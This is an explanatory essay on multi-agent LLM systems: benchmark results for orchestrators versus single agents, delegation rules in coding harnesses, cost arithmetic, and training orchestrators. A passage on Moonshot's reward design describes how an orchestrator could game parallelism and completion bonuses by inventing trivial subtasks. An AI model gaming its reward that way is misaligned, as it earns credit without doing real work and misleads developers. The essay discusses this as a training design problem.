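*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest independent comparison, reached similar conclusions almost a year earlier. It tested nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. It compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs: independent agents whose outputs are merged at the end, an orchestrator with subagents, agents that debate, and a hybrid of the last two. Every design had the same tools and a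 similar total budget for reasoning.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Best of the four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
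| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

The orchestrator helped greatly with financial analysis, where one subagent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations. It did badly at planning tasks such as crafting a wall in Minecraft, which a single agent did in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The orchestrator gave one subagent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third subagent did any necessary work. Kim and colleagues had rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex, so the opposite results fit the view that dependencies between steps matter more than difficulty.

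The programming results also agree with Yuan and colleagues. Web research is a partial exception, because the orchestrator gained almost nothing there. Delegating a research task doesn't help if the subagents can't find anything useful working separately.

Coordination also used up the token budget. The orchestrator design averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Both had about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so the orchestrator design had roughly 170 tokens per turn and the single agent had 670. A system with a larger budget might lose less, but it would cost more.

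Kim and colleagues also fitted a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this is weaker, as the estimate behind the threshold loses statistical significance after correcting for the relatedness of results from the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent was well below 45%, and adding an orchestrator still made results worse. A weak model has more room to improve, but it may also be bad at delegating. *The Harness Effect* (2026) found subagents reliable enough to use with only the two strongest of six models.

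*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in a preregistered study using τ²-Bench's customer-service conversations. One agent planned and spoke to the customer, a second ran the database and a third advised on policy. Across 13 combinations of model and subject, this team did worse than a single agent in 12 and about the same in the other. In the two combinations where the rule most clearly predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

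Poor briefing probably explains part of this. The planner never received descriptions of the database agent's tools, and some of its orders named a tool that didn't exist or gave the wrong inputs. Of the planner's 2,744 orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only 680 exactly as written and refused or diverted 41%. In a small trial, showing the planner the tool descriptions raised the share carried out as written to 13 of 18, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with that change. So their result counts against this team of agents more than against orchestrators in general. The models were also fairly small, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

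### How much has to cross

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M the message that one agent writes from C for another. Since M comes only from C, it can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

An agent that has the context C could always write the message M itself and answer from it, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than that of an agent that has only M. This assumes that the agent with C uses its context perfectly and that the agent with M finds no new information. A subagent that searches the web does find new information, although a single agent could run the same search.

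They tested this with four models on questions that combine several facts, giving each design the same limit on thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8%, and five multi-agent designs averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6%, and the best multi-agent design averaged 42.3%. But when they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a chain of agents did better than a single agent.

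Real contexts are rarely full of random words, but they do get long. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the resulting trade-off. A long context makes each step more likely to fail, and each handover loses some information. If ε is the chance that a step fails, its loss is −log(1 − ε), so adding up losses corresponds to multiplying the chances of success. Suppose that every token of context adds λ to a step's loss, each step adds k tokens, and a handover adds a loss of h and a summary of s tokens. A chain of agents that each take one step then beats a single agent once the task has more than

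2(h + λs) / (λk)

steps. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h / λk).

In their illustration, λ is 0.000005, k is 400, h is 0.02 and s is 300. With these values, one agent should handle tasks of up to 21 steps alone, and on much longer tasks each agent should take four or five steps. If a model works equally well at any context length, λ is zero and a handover never improves accuracy, as Tran and Kiela's argument implies, though it might still save tokens.

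Anchan and Sen tested the model by having GPT-OSS-20B keep a running balance for ledgers of financial transactions. The split version started a fresh context every five transactions, with a short note from the previous agent. The table shows the share of 100 ledgers that ended with the correct balance.

| Transactions | One growing context | Fresh context every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
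| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

As the context grew, the chance of getting a transaction wrong rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. For 100 transactions, the split version read 0.2 million tokens per ledger instead of 2 million. The model was small and ran at its low reasoning setting, so the strongest models of late 2026 could probably handle much longer contexts before making more errors. All three ledger lengths were above the predicted break-even point of ten transactions, so the experiment didn't test whether a single agent does better on shorter ledgers.

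The bridge rule's count of links between steps is a rough guide, but whether work can be split between agents depends more on the size of an adequate briefing. In the ledgers, a transaction could cancel one from up to twelve steps earlier and give only its number, so several links could cross a boundary between agents. Splitting still worked because a note of about 200 tokens could hold the balance, the amounts on hold and the last twelve transactions. In a large repository, a later step may need thousands of lines of information, which no short note can replace.

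A single agent that resets its context between parts of a task gets the same benefit as separate agents with fresh contexts, as Anchan and Sen point out. Separate agents are worth having for parallel work or special skills, or when the harness makes them the easiest way to get a clean context.

How the orchestrator divides the work also matters with newer models. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asked agents to build a server for a language model and scored the income the server would earn per hour of processor time. Requiring at least five subagent tasks raised Claude Opus 5.5's result from $7.31 to $10.32 but cut GPT-6.1 Sol's from $9.70 to $2.09. The comparison appears to rest on one run per condition, so chance may account for some of the difference. But GPT-6.1 Sol had also reserved all work on the graphics processors for its main agent, so its subagents could not test the code that had to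 run fast.

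## How orchestrating models delegate in practice

In practice, an orchestrator delegates according to the instructions its developer put in the harness and the habits it picked up in training, without calculating what a split will save. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions that two coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, gave their models in October 2026.

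OpenAI and Anthropic both generally discourage delegation. OpenAI tells Codex not to start subagents unless they are requested by the user or in the project's instruction files, and says a request for depth or thoroughness doesn't count. Anthropic leaves the decision to Claude but advises it, "When in doubt, don't spawn." Claude Code also has a tool that can run dozens of agents from a script, but Claude may use it only if the user has asked for work on that scale.

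### The rules and the errors behind them

OpenAI has Codex start with a short plan that separates the work its next step depends on from work that can run in parallel. Codex should do the urgent, blocking work itself. Suppose a test is failing and the agent can't continue until it finds which function raises the error. If it delegates that search to a subagent, it has to write a brief and then wait for the result, with no work done in parallel. Updating the documentation is a better task to delegate because the fix doesn't depend on it.

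Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants the main agent to repeat work it has delegated. The agent is most likely to do this while it waits, since the unanswered question is still in its context. Repeating the work uses twice the compute and may produce two answers that the agent has to reconcile. OpenAI tells Codex to work on something that doesn't overlap, and Anthropic tells Claude to wait for the result.

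When several subagents edit code, OpenAI requires each to have its own set of files. Otherwise two agents can read the same file and make different changes, and whichever saves last may erase the other's work. Claude Code can instead give a subagent its own copy of the repository, which delays the conflict until someone merges the copies. Neither method prevents conflicts between files. If one agent renames a function while another writes a new call to the old name, both edits are saved but the program breaks. The two tasks weren't separable, which is the problem the bridge edges in the previous section were meant to detect.

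Anthropic's longest advice is about the brief Claude writes for another agent, which should state the goal, what Claude has already ruled out, which files are worth reading and where the job ends. Both the brief and the summary that comes back leave out detail, and neither agent can tell what the other has missed. Anthropic adds that if Claude can't write a clear brief, it doesn't understand the task well enough to hand it off.

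Anthropic described its multi-agent research system in June 2025. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sent subagents running the cheaper Sonnet 4 to search the web. When the lead agent gave a brief as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and two to four subagents for a comparison. The system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

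A brief can also contain too much. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied only the background that subagents received on 50 questions from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark. Subagents given an instruction and no background got 86% right, those also given the orchestrator's whole history got 84%, and those given a selection chosen by the orchestrator got 96%. The selection's lead is only five or six questions, so chance may explain some of it. Both coding harnesses nonetheless let the main agent copy its entire conversation into a subagent. This avoids leaving anything out, but the subagent has to reread all of it at every step.

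Under Anthropic's rules, Claude shouldn't delegate a check it could run itself. If it wants a second opinion on code, it should also leave out its own conclusion, because an agent that receives a hypothesis tends to confirm it.

### How often models misjudge the split

Instructions of this kind don't determine how often a model delegates. *MS-Eval*, from October 2026, tested eight models on 166 office tasks, such as managing course records, analysing sales data or surveying research papers. For each task, annotators wrote a plan specifying which subagents, if any, to start, when, and for what. Of these plans, 89 use subagents and 77 use none.

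The next table shows how often each model's choice differed from the plan and how its results compare with its own results as a single agent. The cost column gives the average cost with delegation divided by the average cost without it, for solved tasks that the model delegated.

| Model | Delegated, plan uses no subagents (of 77) | Worked alone, plan uses subagents (of 89) | Total | Change in success, all tasks | Relative cost |
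|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 7 | 79 | −21.7 points | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 | 35 | 58 | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 8 | 58 | +4.2 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 45 | 58 | +10.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44 | 15 | 59 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46 | 14 | 60 | +10.2 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39 | 24 | 63 | +1.2 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 | 71 | 78 | +3.6 | 1.7 |

Six of the eight models disagreed with the plan on 58 to 63 tasks, or a bit over a third, although some of them delegated more than twice as often as others. These six differ much more in how readily they delegate than in how well they choose which tasks to delegate. GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed on 79 tasks, which is no better than an agent that delegated every time, since that agent would disagree on 77.

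Changing the list of available subagents has a similar effect. With three general helpers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash over-delegated on 7 tasks and under-delegated on 47, for a total of 54 errors. With specialists such as a financial analyst and a report builder, which the table above uses, it over-delegated on 44 and under-delegated on 15, for a total of 59. When it had the general helpers but was required to plan before taking any other action, the total was 61. None of these changes made the model better at judging which tasks to delegate.

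Models also split tasks badly after rightly deciding to delegate. *MS-Eval* found that between 29% and 53% of the jobs that models gave to subagents matched jobs in the plans. In one literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly sent five researchers to read about five topics in parallel, then started another subagent just to write the Word document. That subagent took 70 steps, while a single agent had finished the whole task in 51.

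The plans are a questionable standard, though. The annotators looked for chances to work in parallel and to keep bulky searches out of the main agent's context, but they didn't measure whether delegating was worth the cost. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the plans and followed them almost perfectly, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. On solved tasks, it needed about 13% fewer *critical steps* (the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel batch) but cost about 3.2 times as much. By the cost-benefit rule, many of the 89 tasks are worth delegating only when speed justifies the extra cost.

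Delegation also doesn't explain all of the changes in success. Kimi K3 solved 26 tasks that it had failed as a single agent, but it hadn't used a subagent on 13 of them. MiniMax-M3 also gained 26 tasks and didn't delegate on 24 of them. The longer instructions may have helped, or the second attempt may have gone better by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's losses are more clearly linked to delegation. It failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, and the researchers traced 33 of those failures to bad or unchecked results passed from one agent to the next.

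### An orchestrator that can only delegate

Ruan and colleagues removed the choice between working and delegating. Their orchestrator has two actions:

A = { Delegate(I, C, T, M), Finish(y) }.

To delegate, the orchestrating model writes an instruction, selects the context, grants a set of tools and names a model to do the work. To finish, it submits the answer. It can't search, run code or edit files, so it has to leave that work to subagents, but it still decides what to delegate next and when to stop. In the experiments it had ten attempts, and each subagent had up to 50 steps.

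This keeps search results and error logs out of the orchestrator's context. But even to open one small file, the orchestrator has to write a brief, start a new agent and read its report, and this is the kind of task Anthropic tells Claude to do itself.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the system scored 80.0% on GAIA, compared with 66.1% for the best single-agent framework on the same model. On Terminal-Bench it scored 52.9%, compared with 34.3%. The advantage was less reliable with other subagents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the subagent, the system scored 76% on software issues, while a simple coding agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 alone scored 84%.

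The system's gain on GAIA came at a cost of $0.79 per question, about 11 times the $0.07 for a simple Gemini agent, which scored 49.1%. Another model also reviewed and summarised each subagent's work. Ruan and colleagues allowed the single agents 500 steps, equal to ten attempts of 50 steps, but didn't match spending. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of delegating from that of spending more. Gains were much smaller on most kinds of task in the previous section's comparisons, which matched token budgets.

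### When a cheaper model saves money

An orchestrator can also hand work to a model that costs less than itself. Park and colleagues mention this as a known way to save money, though the methods they tested were different ones. Their cost formula is still useful for working out when it pays. Each time the model runs, the user pays

C = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O,

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache (text the provider has already processed), W is new text written to the cache, U is new text left out of it, O is the model's output, and each p is a price per token. In their tests Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.22 per million tokens for cached text, $5.50 for cache writes and $22 for output. Sonnet 5.5 cost half as much on all three.

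The model rereads the cached text at every step, which accounted for as much as 73% of the bill in the longest sessions analysed. A subagent therefore saves money partly by starting with a short context, whichever model it runs on.

Suppose an Opus agent needs 20 steps to search a repository, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of results and produces 250 tokens of output. A subagent starts with 14,000 tokens, mostly Claude Code's standard instructions and tool descriptions. The orchestrator writes a 1,200-token brief and reads a 500-token report. The table gives the cost of the search, including the brief and the report.

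| Who does the search | Main agent's context is 20,000 tokens | Main agent's context is 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent, on Opus 5.5 | 50¢ | 85¢ |
| A subagent on Opus 5.5 | 59¢ | 62¢ |
| A subagent on Sonnet 5.5 | 31¢ | 35¢ |

Early in a session, delegating a search to a subagent on the same model costs more than doing the search directly. Late in a session, delegating costs less, and running the subagent on Sonnet saves another 27 cents.

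The saving shrinks if the cheaper model needs more steps. In the benchmark runs by Park and colleagues, stronger models generally finished in fewer steps, and the average run on one set of software issues took from 8 to 63 steps, depending on the model. If Sonnet took 40 steps for the search instead of 20, the search would cost 67 cents in the long session, more than with the Opus subagent.

If the main agent has to redo the search whenever the subagent fails, using Sonnet in the long session still saves money as long as Sonnet fails less than about 59% of the time. But this assumes that the main agent notices every failure. If it accepts a wrong result, the harm can easily exceed 50 cents.

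Ruan and colleagues measured the trade-off directly, using models that are now fairly old. They kept Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and varied only the subagents' model.

| Subagents' model | GAIA accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.5% | $0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.3% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |
| Orchestrator chooses each time | 72.1% | $0.70 |
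| The same, after tuning its instructions | 75.2% | $0.57 |

Using DeepSeek instead of Gemini for the subagents saved 65 cents per question but lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. That is about $5.40 saved for each correct answer lost, so the cheaper subagents were the better choice unless a correct answer was worth more than that.

Ruan and colleagues let an orchestrator choose a model for each job, with the aim of combining the strengths of several models. They improved its choices by having another model rewrite its instructions over five rounds, based on past successes and costs. But sending a random 66% of the questions to the all-Gemini system and the rest to the all-DeepSeek one would cost the same $0.57 on average and get about 75.9% right. The tuned orchestrator had therefore learned to avoid some choices that weren't worth the money, but it hadn't shown any skill at matching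 models to jobs.

Using cheaper subagents may be safer than using a cheaper orchestrator. Replacing the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while keeping the Gemini subagents lowered accuracy to 57.0%, and the cost was still $0.36. Qwen3-8B is much weaker than DeepSeek-V3.2, so the comparison is uneven.

### Training an orchestrator

Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash acting as the orchestrator. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, and the cost rose from $0.36 to $0.68 because the trained model made 56% more attempts. It had partly learned to keep trying for longer. Imitation also passes on the teacher model's behavior, including any tendency to split tasks too often.

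Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning for the "agent swarm" in Kimi K2.5, an open model it released in early 2026. It trained only the orchestrator and left the subagents' weights fixed. If both had been learning, a failure could have come from a bad brief or from bad work on a good brief, and the reward couldn't have distinguished them. The reward had three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish.

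The main part of the reward, r_perf, depends on whether the system completes the whole task well. Training on r_perf alone can lead an orchestrator to never split work, which Moonshot called serial collapse. An untrained orchestrator divides work badly, so its early attempts at delegation tend to fail, and it may stop delegating before it learns to do it better. Tool use can collapse under a call penalty for much the same reason. Moonshot countered serial collapse with r_parallel, which rewards starting subagents.

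That bonus creates the opposite problem, because the orchestrator could earn it by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. The term r_finish therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by inventing trivial subtasks, so Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, and by the end the reward depended only on the result.

Moonshot also limited critical steps instead of total steps, and *MS-Eval* borrowed its efficiency measure from Moonshot. Dividing 60 steps of work equally among three parallel subagents leaves a critical path of 20 steps, plus the orchestrator's own. Dividing them into 55 and 5 leaves 55, so the split gains almost nothing. The measure discourages splits that don't save time, but it doesn't count the tokens used by subagents that finish sooner. A developer who cares about the bill would need a separate penalty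 for those tokens.

In *MS-Eval*, Kimi K3, a later model in the family, worked alone on about half the tasks where the plan used subagents. It was the only model for which delegating cost slightly less than working alone.

### How one bad summary spreads

One of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol failed in *MS-Eval* when it delegated to subagents was about the workload of teaching assistants. A data analyst subagent took only a few steps and returned a summary that had lost information. Other subagents then used that summary to produce the spreadsheet, a page of notes and an email. The failed attempt took 41 critical steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the task alone in 21.

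In an invented example of such an error, a user asks for the number of ungraded assignments per teaching assistant across all courses. The orchestrator tells the analyst only to "summarise the teaching assistants' workload". The analyst opens the course system, which lists 50 assignments per page, reads only the first of three pages and reports, "12 assistants, 50 ungraded assignments, workload evenly spread." The error is hard to notice later because every number matches what the analyst saw and the report doesn't mention the other two pages.

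The orchestrator passes the summary to three builders. The spreadsheet, the notes and the email are all neatly formatted and agree with each other, so the orchestrator tells the user that the workload is evenly spread. In fact, one assistant has most of the 80 assignments on the remaining pages.

A better brief could have prevented the error by asking for every course, a row for each assignment and the number of pages read. But the orchestrator may not know that the data is split into pages when it writes the brief, so it is best to check the summary when it comes back. One call to the course system for the total would return 130 instead of 50. The orchestrator could then send the analyst back for the missing pages before the builders started work.

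Checking at the end is less effective. A reviewer who compared the email with the spreadsheet would find no discrepancy, because both came from the same summary. To find an error, the reviewer would have to go back to the course system, and by then the builders' work would need redoing as well.

In the version of the benchmark with specialist subagents, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol, as the main agent, to trust any output that met the agreed format. This instruction worked against such a check, because a summary can meet the format and still leave out most of the data. The benchmark's own plan for a literature survey is stricter. After five subagents have each read a paper, the main agent must confirm that all five papers appear exactly once before work starts on the spreadsheet or the slides.
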